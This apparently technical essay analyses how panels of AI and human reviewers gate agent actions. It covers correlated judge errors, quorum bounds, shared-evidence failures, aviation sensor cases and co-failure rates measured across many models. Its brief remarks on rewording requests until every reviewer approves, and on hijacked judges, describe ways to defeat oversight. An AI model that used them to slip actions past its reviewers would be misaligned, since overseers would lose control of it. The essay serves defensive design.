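A panel can outperform every one of its members even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports this for 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops, with a mean error correlation of 0.36. This is more likely when the members are about equally good, because their votes can then correct one another's errors. When one member is much better than the rest, it is usually right when the others outvote it.

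Correlation also varies between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges with publicly available weights and found that the mean correlation in subsets of at least five ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. The table gives each study's overall figures. Its correlations for the panel of ten models and for the human annotators are the values implied by the Kish formula.

| Panel | Sources | Mean error correlation | Effective number of sources |
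|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 models | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, main panel | 10 models | about 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, human labels for the same sentence pairs | 10 labels | about 0.08 | 5.8 |

In *SynthAVE*, configurations from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, and those from different families 0.34. This gap is much larger than the one Kohli found, so using several families is probably still worthwhile. Using the same model with a new prompt adds much less.

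These accuracy comparisons also assume that no attacker controls any of the judges. A gate that has to tolerate a hijacked judge needs several judges, even if the best one alone is more accurate than the panel.

### From answering questions to approving actions

In most of these experiments, models answered questions or graded text, and Kohli warns that correlations could differ for tasks such as code review. A reviewer in a gate may also be able to query the system itself. Tieman and Markou note that memory, tools and communication between agents could make failures either more or less alike.

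An overall error correlation mixes false approvals with false blocks, so a gate's designers should also measure the two separately. In Kohli's test, the panel was worth 2.40 independent sources on pairs whose correct label was "neutral" but only 1.85 on contradictions. A gate's reviewers might likewise make nearly identical mistakes about unsafe actions even if their mistakes about safe actions vary. Designers have to test the reviewers on unsafe actions alone to learn how well they prevent false approvals.

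Even then, the correlation can be misleading. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers missed nearly every command that the model reviewer missed, yet the correlation between their errors and the model's works out to only about 0.09. It is small mainly because the humans missed 86% of all the commands and the model only 11%. With error rates that far apart, the correlation couldn't have been higher than about 0.14.

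A designer also can't put the effective number of sources into a formula such as N ≥ 2k + 1, because that number describes how much an average varies, not how often every source is wrong at once. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.39. Any two then both miss about 4.5% of unsafe actions. But all three might miss the same 4.5%, or they might never all miss the same action, so a gate that requires unanimous approval could let through about 4.5% of unsafe actions or none.

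Reviewers' errors may also coincide more often on real proposals than on test questions. Researchers usually choose test questions without regard to which ones fool every judge, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request until all the reviewers accept it. An agent that revises its plan after every refusal could do the same without any bad intent. Both processes select for cases in which the reviewers make the same mistake, so the average error correlation on a fixed set of questions probably understates the problem.

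The evidence therefore justifies rejecting independence as a default assumption for model reviewers, but the specific figures may not apply to a given gate. Measuring the correlation among one's own reviewers takes fairly few items, since Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300. Estimating how often all of them miss the same unsafe action takes far more items. If a gate's reviewers never all fail together in 300 independently chosen unsafe cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

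## How many sources still count when several depend on the same input?

Reviewers are often wrong together because they read the same input, and a designer can trace that dependence. In the replica gate, one stale zero from the monitoring service can make the metric, the model reviewer and the human all wrong. The gate tolerates only two wrong sources, so this single fault can defeat it.

The mistake is to choose k by counting the things that might break, when the theorem counts wrong sources.

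### Counting causes

Suppose that up to k causes can be active at once and that each reaches at most r sources. At worst, kr sources are wrong, so kr takes the place of k in the earlier conditions. A gate with a trusted combiner needs q ≥ kr + 1 to prevent false approvals and q ≤ N − kr to avoid false blocks. Together these give

N ≥ 2kr + 1

To tolerate one cause that reaches two sources, the gate needs five sources and three approvals. Three sources would be enough if every fault stayed within one source. The stale zero reaches three sources, so tolerating it takes seven. If several deciders have to agree without a trusted combiner or signatures, the gate needs 3kr + 1 participants, where k is the number of causes and r is the number of sources each cause reaches. For one cause that reaches two sources, that is seven participants.

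New sources can make things worse, because each extra reader of a shared feed adds one source but raises the number the gate needs by two. For example, if a designer adds two more reviewers that read the same dashboard, N rises from five to seven, but r rises from three to five, so the gate now needs eleven sources.

### Listing which sources can fail together

The formula treats every group of r sources as if it might fail together. A designer who knows which sources share a cause can often manage with fewer, by listing the sets that can fail together. For the replica gate, the list might be:

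- the metric, the model reviewer and the human
- the flow log
- the transaction status

A trusted combiner can always decide correctly if and only if no two sets on the list together cover all the sources. This assumes that every source can judge the fact in question and that, in any given case, all the wrong reports come from a single set on the list. If two causes can be active at once, the list must therefore also include their combined sets.

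If two sets cover everything, the argument about Monday and Tuesday applies. One set lies on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the combiner receives the same reports on both days.

If no two listed sets together cover all the sources, the combiner can approve an action when all the refusing sources fit inside one listed set, and block it otherwise. When the action is safe, only wrong sources refuse, so they fit inside one set and the combiner approves. When the action is unsafe, only wrong sources approve, so the approving sources fit inside one set. The refusing sources can't also fit inside one, because the two sets would then cover all the sources. The combiner therefore blocks the action.

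The replica gate passes this test with five sources, although the formula requires seven. Under the rule, the flow log and the transaction status can together block a deletion that the other three sources approve. They can also approve a deletion that the other three reject, which many designers would dislike because it overrules the human. Giving the human a veto prevents this but causes more false blocks.

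However, if one administrator account can alter both the flow log and the transaction status, those two sources form another set on the list. Together, that set and the first one cover all five sources, so no rule works for the gate.

When there is no trusted combiner and no signatures, no three of the sets an adversary could corrupt may together cover all the participants. This condition comes from Hirt and Maurer's work on groups that compute a result together while keeping their inputs private. Lampkins and Ostrovsky (2013), in *Communication-Efficient MPC for General Adversary Structures*, credit Hirt and Maurer with beginning the study of adversaries who can corrupt any set from a predefined collection. Most earlier work, they note, had assumed a fixed fraction of the players. Hirt and Maurer proved that such a computation is possible without cryptographic assumptions if no three of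 the sets cover everyone. Later work showed that with cryptography it is enough that no two do.

Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, prove the three-set condition for agreement when messages arrive on time. To show that the condition is necessary, they split the participants into three groups and reuse the three cases of the reviewer, East and West, with a group in place of each of those three.

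They also give an example in which a count would rule out agreement but the list shows it is possible. There are five participants, a to e. Any two of a, b and c can fail together, while d and e fail only alone. Since two can fail at once, the usual bound requires seven participants. But covering d and e takes two sets, and no single remaining set contains a, b and c. No three sets therefore cover all five participants, so five are enough.

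Data stored on several servers needs a stricter condition. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) requires that no four sets cover all the servers when messages may be late. A write may miss one set of servers, and a later read may go ahead without another. Among the servers that took part in both, a third set may be lying. If the remaining servers all fit inside a fourth set, the reader can't rule out that they are lying as well. If the writers sign their data, one honest server with the latest version is enough, so the condition is only that no three sets cover all the servers. These conditions apply to a gate that keeps its record of past approvals on such servers.

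Malkhi and Reiter also consider the case where servers are grouped into separate clusters and at most one cluster fails at a time. Each cluster then counts as a single server, however many machines it contains. A gate with a trusted combiner needs three clusters of sources, since two are too few even if they contain a hundred sources.

Someone still has to list which sources could fail together. Junqueira and Marzullo note that engineers usually either rebuild the system until its parts fail independently, or raise the tolerated number of failures and add machines. Working out from failure probabilities which machines are unlikely to all fail at once is NP-hard in general. It becomes easy if each machine has one relevant label, such as the room it is in, and only machines with the same label tend to fail together. For a gate, the label could be the database that a source ultimately reads,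 although a real source usually needs several labels.

Attackers can also use the list as a guide. Malkhi and Reiter describe a variant in which readers take the most common answer, so they don't need the list and it can stay hidden. This variant needs at least 5k servers to tolerate any k faulty ones, instead of 4k + 1.

### The fewest causes that can force an approval

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu consider shared evidence from the attacker's side. They list the causes that could contribute to an approval and the sources each one reaches, including a private cause for each source's own mistakes. The "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of these causes that together reach enough sources to approve the action.

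When the replica gate requires three approvals, the cut is 1 because the stale zero alone reaches three sources. If the human queried the database directly instead of reading the summary, the stale zero would reach only two sources. An approval would then need a second cause, so the cut would be 2.

The cut is at most q, because q private mistakes are always enough. It is at least q/r, because each cause reaches at most r sources. A panel of any size can have a cut of 1 if all its members read the same feed.

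He and Yu prove that adding sources without raising the number of approvals required can't increase the cut, the smallest number of causes that can reach enough sources to approve an action. Any group of sources that could approve the action before still can, and the same causes still reach that group. But adding a source can lower the cut. With three sources that use separate evidence and two approvals required, for example, the cut is 2. If a fourth source reads the same metric as the first, one stale metric reaches two approvers and the cut falls to 1.

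To raise the cut, a designer has to replace a source, give it separate evidence or require more approvals. Requiring more approvals also makes it easier to block safe actions. With four approvals required, the replica gate's cut rises to 2, but any two refusals now block a deletion. If the monitoring service reported queries that weren't running, the three sources that depend on it would stop a safe deletion. The cut covers only false approvals, whereas the condition N ≥ 2kr + 1 also covers false refusals.

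The cut also depends on how far back the designer traces the evidence. He and Yu give an example of two data services that query the same database. Suppose two reviewers must both approve an action, and each uses a different service. The cut is 2 if the list of causes stops at the services, but 1 if it includes the database. Finding another shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it, so a cut computed from an incomplete list may be too high.

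If the cut is at least k + 1, no set of k causes can produce an unsafe approval. He and Yu prove this under three assumptions. Approving an unsafe action must count as an error, every wrong approval must trace back to an active cause on the list, and the list must include every source that a cause reaches. The last two are hard to verify. He and Yu acknowledge that hidden dependencies and incomplete or forged records of where evidence came from can make sources look more separate than they are.

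The cut is pessimistic in one respect, because a source that a cause reaches may still report correctly. For example, a reviewer may find a reading of exactly zero suspicious and check it.

He and Yu propose a controller that computes the cut twice. It first uses the planned evidence to choose the reviewers. After they vote to approve, it computes the cut again from records of what each one actually read, treating any unknown dependency as shared. If the cut is too low, the controller denies the action, and approval then requires a new arrangement with fresh judgments. The second calculation is useful because a reviewer with tools may read a different source from the one its designers planned.

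### Shared and separate evidence in simulation

The replica-deletion task is one of 120 that He and Yu wrote to test these ideas on real models. Each reviewer receives the request, a standard prompt and evidence from one of the three instruments, but doesn't see the other reviewers' evidence.

If all three reviewers receive the metric's package, they all see the false zero. If each receives a different package, two see evidence of active clients and, if they act on it, can outvote the one who sees the false zero under a two-of-three rule. Other tasks follow the same pattern. In one group, the summary of an access request cites an invented emergency, while the incident system and the access directory hold the true record.

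He and Yu published the design of this test without results from real models. Their figures come from a separate simulation that simulates each reviewer with random draws. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the simulated panels approved after a fault corrupted some of the evidence.

| Reviewers | Evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, used three times | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
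| Three models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, used three times | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These rates follow from the parameters that He and Yu programmed. A reviewer whose evidence was corrupt approved with a fixed, high probability, independently of the others. Using three different models changed little because the program did not make them any better at spotting a false reading. As He and Yu say, the simulation confirms that the code matches the formulas. Their 120 tasks are meant to test whether real models approve actions based on false evidence as readily as the simulated reviewers did.

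The good result for one model with separate evidence also depends on the list of causes omitting any fault in the model itself. He and Yu note that including such a fault would expose this panel to it and lower the panel's cut to 1. The correlations measured between AI judges suggest that a shared weakness like this is a real concern, even among models from different companies.

A panel with separate feeds also has more feeds that can be corrupted. Suppose each feed is corrupt for one unsafe request in a hundred, and no two feeds are corrupt at once. Over 10,000 unsafe requests, a panel with one shared feed gets corrupt readings on 100 requests and approves about 97 of them. A panel with three separate feeds gets a corrupt reading on 300 requests but approves only about 20 of them. Under the simulation's assumptions, separate feeds still lead to far fewer unsafe approvals, but the advantage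 is smaller than in the table.

He and Yu also varied the size of the panel and the number of sources that the fault reached:

| Sources | Approvals required | Sources the fault reaches | Cut | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% |

When every source reads the corrupt feed, a larger panel does slightly worse than a single source. Each source is then more likely to be wrong than right, and a majority vote makes a wrong decision even more likely.

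In the fifth row, the gate failed in 11.6% of runs, even though the formula implies that five sources and three approvals should be enough when k = 1 and r = 2. It failed because the three sources without corrupt evidence sometimes made mistakes of their own, at a rate of roughly 4% each according to He and Yu's formula. The chance that at least one of the three was wrong is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. The two sources with corrupt evidence both approved in about 88% of runs, so the gate should fail in roughly 10% of runs. He and Yu's exact calculation gives 10.4%, and the observed 11.6% is within the expected scatter for only 450 runs.

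The gate failed only when the shared fault and at least one ordinary mistake occurred together. A five-source gate can tolerate two wrong reports, so a fault that reaches two sources leaves no room for ordinary errors. To tolerate one such error as well, the gate has to withstand three wrong reports, which takes seven sources and four approvals. At the same error rates, a seven-source gate would fail in about 1.3% of runs when the fault reaches two of its sources.

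### Two blocked sensors and a working third

Aircraft designers have long used three copies of important sensors so that two good ones can outvote a bad one. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off southern France during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. It had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

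The aviation writer Albright (2016) reproduces the findings of the bureau's full report. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. Both sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which was so close in time and angle that the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

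The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic stall protection worked. The protection relied on the blocked sensors and never engaged. The stall warning did sound, at close to the correct angle, so investigators concluded that sensor 3 was working at that moment.

The crash had other causes besides the blocked sensors. The crew had no training for this kind of flight and improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000. When they applied full power, the tail was still trimmed to push the nose up, and they lost control.

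Another sign of the fault was a disagreement between two estimates of the aircraft's weight. The aircraft's computers calculated one from the angle of attack and the other from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The disagreement triggered a message on a cockpit display to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. Comparing the estimates could reveal the fault because ice in the sensors did not affect the second one.

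In a later incident, the vote itself went wrong. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the manufacturer's analysis, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze about eight minutes after takeoff, both at about 4.5 degrees. The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much from it. They used only sensors 1 and 2 to control the aircraft unless they had rejected one of them.

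Stall protection engages at a lower angle as an aircraft speeds up. When that angle dropped below the frozen reading, the computers reacted as if a stall were close and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working. The fault message the crew later found also named sensor 3.

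The captain stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the control stick. Technicians on the ground looked at the three readings and suggested that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the unit that processed the second sensor's readings. This disabled the stall protection, and they landed safely.

With three sensors, the computers could tolerate one wrong reading, but the ice caused two. Marzullo's method with k = 1 would have made the same mistake, because it also rejects the report that disagrees with the other two. The A321's three sensors were all the same part, so the ice could have blocked any added sensors of that type too. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, has started a research project on how to detect or withstand simultaneous, consistent errors from several air-data sensors, after incidents in which such errors escaped the existing checks.

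A more promising safeguard is a source that works on a different principle. The United States uses this approach for missile warnings and calls it "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, radars detect the missile itself, and officers look for confirmation from both before they treat a warning as reliable. Sunlight reflected from clouds might fool an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. The two kinds of report still have to travel separately, since a faulty computer that handled both could produce a false satellite detection and a matching radar track. For the replica gate, the flow log and the transaction status have a similar advantage over two dashboards, as long as no single account or machine can alter both.

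## What happens to the bounds when honest sources are wrong together?

Sources that read separate evidence can still make the same mistake, because some unsafe actions look safe to almost any reviewer. The bound N ≥ 2k + 1 does not account for this because it applies only when every honest source is right.

Suppose a gate requires approval from three of its five sources. None of the sources is adversarial, but each wrongly approves 1% of unsafe actions. Depending on how those mistakes coincide, the gate may let through almost no unsafe actions, or more than a single source would.

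### A common cause behind a tenth of the errors

If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular sources approve an unsafe action while the other two block it is 0.01³ × 0.99². There are ten ways to choose the three. With the small chances of four or five wrong approvals included, the gate lets through about one in 100,000 unsafe actions.

Reliability engineers have long distrusted figures like this. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on failures with a shared cause, and date the first guideline on modeling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. The simple beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent.

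Suppose β is 0.1. The common cause then makes all five sources approve the same 0.1% of unsafe actions. The sources' separate mistakes add less than 0.001 percentage points, so the gate lets through about 0.1%. That is 100 times the rate if all errors were independent, even though nine-tenths of each source's errors are independent.

More sources of the same kind can't lower this figure. A gate with 101 sources that required 51 approvals would also let through 0.1%. He and Yu prove more generally in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that if some event makes enough honest sources approve an unsafe action, the rate of false approvals is at least the probability of that event.

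Adding one check that doesn't share the cause helps much more. Suppose a program that queries the database directly must also approve, and it wrongly approves 10% of unsafe actions, independently of the other sources. Its false approval rate is ten times theirs, but adding it cuts the gate's rate from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their model, a single auditor that uses a different AI model and different tools from the system under audit can catch more than any number of auditors that share them. They concede that reviewers with no components in common may still miss the same difficult cases.

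Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how large β might be for AI judges. They start from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and assume that each judge misses 10% of faults. At most about 46% of a judge's misses could then come from a cause that affects all the judges. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 puts β between 0.5% and 5% for electronic systems of diverse design. In the five-source gate, a β of 5% would let through about 0.05% of unsafe actions, and a β of 46% about 0.46%. The 46% figure is an upper limit derived from judges that labeled text, so it is only a rough guide to what a panel of reviewers might do.

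*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common cause of failure into a majority vote of three models. The models read hazard statements from saved European Chemicals Agency web pages, and each processed nine substances ten times. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70.

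Raising the common-cause share from zero to its maximum hardly changed the vote's estimated failure rate, which went from 3.5–6.1% to 3.5–7.1%. But in this version of the model, the common cause can account for no more errors than the best panel member makes, and GPT-5-mini made none. The result is therefore of little use for judging panels whose members all make some mistakes.

The two weaker models failed together less often than they would have if their errors were independent. Independent errors would have produced about three runs in which both failed. There was at most one, because the vote fails whenever both models do, and it failed only once. All of Gemini's failures came from a single substance, though, so this could easily be luck.

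A faulty combiner did more damage in their calculations. If the voting step fails in 5% of cases, the estimated range rises to 8.3–10.8%, which is little better than using Gemini alone. In the five-source gate, a bug that makes the combiner approve one unsafe action in a thousand also does as much harm as the common cause.

### The worst possible dependence

For a given number of errors, shared causes do the most damage when each one affects exactly three of the five sources, because three wrong approvals are enough to get an unsafe action through the gate. If the shared tenth of the errors came from causes like this, affecting varying combinations of three sources, the gate would let through about 0.17% of unsafe actions, instead of the 0.1% it lets through when each cause affects all five.

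In the worst case, all the errors fall in groups of three. Over 60,000 unsafe actions, each source wrongly approves 600, so the five sources together give 3,000 wrong approvals. Each false approval by the gate requires at least three of these. The gate can therefore make at most 1,000 false approvals, or 1.67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 600 for a single source.

The general limit follows in the same way. If each of N sources wrongly approves a fraction p of unsafe actions, the average number of wrong approvals per unsafe action is Np, whatever the dependence between them. Each false approval by the gate takes at least q of them, so

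q × (rate of false approvals) ≤ Np

and the rate is at most Np/q. The gate reaches this limit if a random group of exactly q sources approves in a fraction Np/q of cases and no source approves in the rest.

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* derives the same limit for majority votes from Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a large panel that decides by majority, q is about N/2, so the limit approaches 2p. Perfect correlation is not the worst case, since five identical copies of one source would let through exactly 1%.

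| Approvals required | Independent errors | A tenth of errors from one common cause | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.18% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.67% |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 0.1% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1% |

If all five sources must approve, the limit is 5 × 1% / 5, or 1%. This also follows more directly, because a unanimous gate falsely approves an action only when every source does. Its false approval rate therefore can't exceed that of its most reliable source, even if the sources have different error rates.

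Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close to this limit, because the human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the model reviewer missed.

Requiring unanimous approval can block more safe actions. If each of the five sources also wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, a unanimous gate could block up to 5% of them, because one refusal is enough. If only three approvals are required, it takes three refusals to block an action, so the limit on false blocks is again 1.67%.

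Adversarial sources make honest errors matter more. If k sources always approve, only q − k of the N − k honest ones need to be wrong, and the limit becomes (N − k)p/(q − k). With one adversarial source in the five-source gate, the limit is 2%, compared with about 0.06% if the honest errors are independent. With two, a single honest error is enough for approval, so the limit rises to 3%, and independent errors give nearly the same figure, 2.97%.

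### Thresholds that allow for honest mistakes

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu add honest mistakes to the counts instead of working out their probability. Let e be the largest number of honest sources that will approve the same unsafe action. As before, u is the number of honest sources that might fail to approve a safe action.

An unsafe action can collect k approvals from adversarial sources and e from mistaken honest ones. To block it, the gate needs

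q > k + e

To approve safe actions, it still needs

q ≤ N − k − u

Both conditions can hold only if N ≥ 2k + e + u + 1. Tolerating an honest source that wrongly approves therefore takes one extra source, compared with two for an adversarial source.

If several deciders must agree over an unreliable network, the gate also needs q > (N + k)/2, the condition given earlier for preventing conflicting approvals. This condition doesn't depend on e, because an honest source that misjudges an action still won't sign two conflicting requests.

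Suppose there are seven sources, with k = 1 and u = 1. A safe action is then guaranteed only five approvals, so q can be at most 5.

- If e = 2, the gate needs at least four approvals to block unsafe actions. A trusted combiner can use a threshold of 4 or 5. Deciders that must agree need more than (7 + 1)/2 = 4 approvals, so only 5 works.
- If e = 4, blocking unsafe actions takes at least six approvals, but a safe action may get only five. No threshold works, even with a trusted combiner.

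Seven sources can handle an e of at most 3 here, with a threshold of 5. Adding an eighth source and raising the threshold to 6 would handle e = 4, but only if the new source doesn't make the same mistake as the other four. If it does, e rises to 5 and the gate needs a ninth source.

He and Yu illustrate this with two hypothetical panels of seven reviewers. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so the gate would need all seven approvals, but only four would be guaranteed. A panel from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, so a threshold of 5 works. The example doesn't establish that mixing families lowers e by this much.

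A designer could instead treat every mistaken source as adversarial and use the older bound, 3(k + e) + 1, which requires ten sources when k = 1 and e = 2. He and Yu call this approach deliberately pessimistic. For the same k and e, their own conditions require only six sources when u = 1, with a threshold of 4.

e can't be an absolute maximum, because all the honest sources might be wrong at once by chance. He and Yu instead define e so that the number of wrong honest sources exceeds it with at most some small probability. For the five-source gate, suppose the designer accepts more than e wrong sources in at most one of every 10,000 unsafe actions. If the errors are independent, e is 2, because three or more sources are wrong about once in 100,000 unsafe actions. The existing threshold of 3 is then enough if no source is adversarial.

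Each source still has a 1% error rate, but with the common cause, all five are wrong together once in 1,000 cases. That is more often than the designer accepts, so e rises to 5 and the gate would need six approvals, which five sources can't provide. No change to the threshold can meet the target, so the designer has to remove the common cause, add a different kind of check or accept a higher risk.

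The value of e also depends on who chooses the actions. If testers estimate it from routine changes, they get an average over those changes, but an attacker who learns which requests fool the reviewers can submit only those. This is why He and Yu require the limit to hold for every action the attacker could choose, which is much harder to establish than an average.

### Why votes alone cannot prove an action safe

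He and Yu's conditions help only if e is known, and it can't be inferred from the votes. They argued that the same votes could accompany a safe action or an unsafe one. Even without an attacker, an action can be unsafe when every source signs correctly, answers on time and votes only once, and every decider reaches the same decision.

Approvals are strong evidence that an action is safe, but how strong depends on how often the sources are wrong together. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe and the gate approves nearly all safe ones. If the sources' errors are independent, about one approved action in 100 million is unsafe. With the common cause it is about one in a million, and under the worst possible dependence about one in 60,000. An operator can't tell from the votes alone which figure applies.

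A tested limit on e makes false approvals rare across many requests, but it doesn't show that any particular action is safe. A trusted program that queries the replica and finds no transactions provides better evidence, because its result depends on the state of the database. But the result proves only what the program checks, so if it doesn't check for replication lag, the deletion may be unsafe even though the result is correct.

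### Why correlation does not determine the co-failure rate

Since e is hard to measure, designers may instead use average correlation or the effective number of sources, which they can estimate from fewer cases. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu use correlations between pairs of reviewers to help choose a panel. But their paper *The Honest Quorum Problem* points out that two panels with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often many reviewers approve the same unsafe action.

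The five-source gate shows how large the difference can be. The table describes three panels that each judge 60,000 unsafe actions. In every panel, each source wrongly approves 600 actions, and any two sources have 300 of these errors in common. Every pair therefore has an error correlation of about 0.49, and the Kish formula gives each panel an effective number of 1.7 sources.

| Panel | How the wrong approvals fall | False approvals if three must approve | False approvals if all five must approve |
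|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 actions get three each | 1,000 (1.67%) | 0 |
| B | 300 actions get five each, 1,500 get one each | 300 (0.5%) | 300 (0.5%) |
| C | 200 actions get five each, 1,000 get two each | 200 (0.33%) | 200 (0.33%) |

Panel A makes five times as many false approvals as panel C when three approvals are required, but none when five are required. A designer who knew only the correlation could not tell which panel was safer or which threshold to choose.

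Panel B resembles the model of AI agent teams in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026). With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise their errors are independent. This model is easy to analyze and gives a pairwise correlation of exactly ρ, but many other error patterns have the same correlation.

Putting the effective number into N ≥ 2k + 1 gives a misleading bound. A value of 1.7 implies that the gate tolerates no adversarial sources. But the gate can withstand two on the 59,000 of panel A's 60,000 actions where every honest source is right, and it fails on the other 1,000 even without an adversary.

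*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the correlation is zero. Three sources are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether either of the others is. In one version, exactly two are wrong in three-quarters of cases and none is wrong in the rest. In another, exactly one is wrong in three-quarters of cases and all three are wrong in the rest.

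The Kish formula gives an effective number of 3 in both versions. In one version, the three sources never all fail together, but a two-of-three vote is wrong in 75% of cases. In the other, all three fail together in 25% of cases, and the vote is wrong in 25%. If the errors were fully independent, the vote would be wrong in 50% of cases. Three sources can therefore be dependent even when every pair has zero correlation.

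Chen uses this example to argue that we need to directly measure the co-failure rate, the fraction of cases in which every source is wrong. No method that selects one of the sources' answers can be right in those cases. For a gate, the false approval rate is at least the co-failure rate among unsafe actions, unless the combiner sometimes blocks actions that every source approves.

### The problems that all 67 models missed

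Chen measured the co-failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as much smaller models. On 330 competition mathematics problems that every model attempted, all 67 missed the same 17, a rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

Chen fitted a Gaussian copula to test whether pairwise correlations could explain this. This model gives each source a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a bell curve, and the source is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. The threshold sets how often the source is wrong, and correlations between the hidden scores set how often two sources are wrong together. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

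The correlation between hidden scores, known as the tetrachoric correlation, is higher than the correlation between the right-or-wrong results. Here they averaged 0.78 and 0.53, respectively. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the lower figure, so it predicted a co-failure rate of only 0.16% and made the gap look like a factor of 32. Most of that gap came from using the wrong kind of correlation.

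The remaining gap grew with the number of models. Chen drew random subsets of the pool and compared the observed rate in each with the prediction of a simpler copula that uses one average correlation. The prediction was necessarily exact for two models, because the copula is fitted to pairs. For all 67, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

A small set of problems that every model gets wrong would explain this pattern. Suppose 5% of problems are like that, and the models err independently on the rest. As the panel grows, the co-failure rate falls toward 5% but no lower. A Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1 predicts that the rate will keep falling toward zero, because with enough models at least one should be right. Chen also tried the Clayton copula, which allows extreme failures to cluster more strongly, but it predicted only 2.6%.

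Other open-ended tasks gave similar results. All 67 models missed the same 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems (4.4%). In a competitive programming test, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%), about three times the rate the simpler copula predicted.

The question format made a large difference. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, they never all missed the same question. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 missed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% among the models that took both versions.

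Guessing probably explains part of this difference, since at least one of 52 models is likely to pick the right answer by chance when there are only a few options. The smaller pool may explain some of it too, since 18 models are more likely than 52 to all be wrong. The number of jointly missed questions also depended on grading. Five AI judges marked the written answers by majority vote. The models would have jointly missed 19 questions if a correct mark had required all five judges, and 3 if it had required only one.

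Limiting reviewers to two verdicts, as a gate does, gives only limited protection against shared errors, even though it resembles the multiple-choice test. In a smaller pool of 15 models, all 15 missed the same 6 of 200 questions from another multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro. A false zero in the query count can also lead all the reviewers of an unsafe request toward approval, rather than leaving them to guess at random.

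Chen's estimates rest on few joint failures, and the pool left out the "thinking" variants of the models. The main run started with the hardest material and stopped about 41% of the way through, so its rates may not apply to easier questions. An error in an answer key could produce the same pattern as a problem too hard for every model. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose known solution passed the grader.

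Error correlation is still useful, even though it can't determine how often the whole panel fails. When Chen compared groups of similarly accurate models, lower correlation was associated with better average accuracy. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 percentage points. The error correlation was 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the repeated answers.

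### A correlation model that fitted the joint errors

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) had viewed the Gaussian copula more favorably in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They turned each of 4,183 medical exam questions into two true-or-false items, one proposing the correct answer and the other a random wrong answer, and gave them to 12 models. The average correlation between the models' hidden scores was 0.55.

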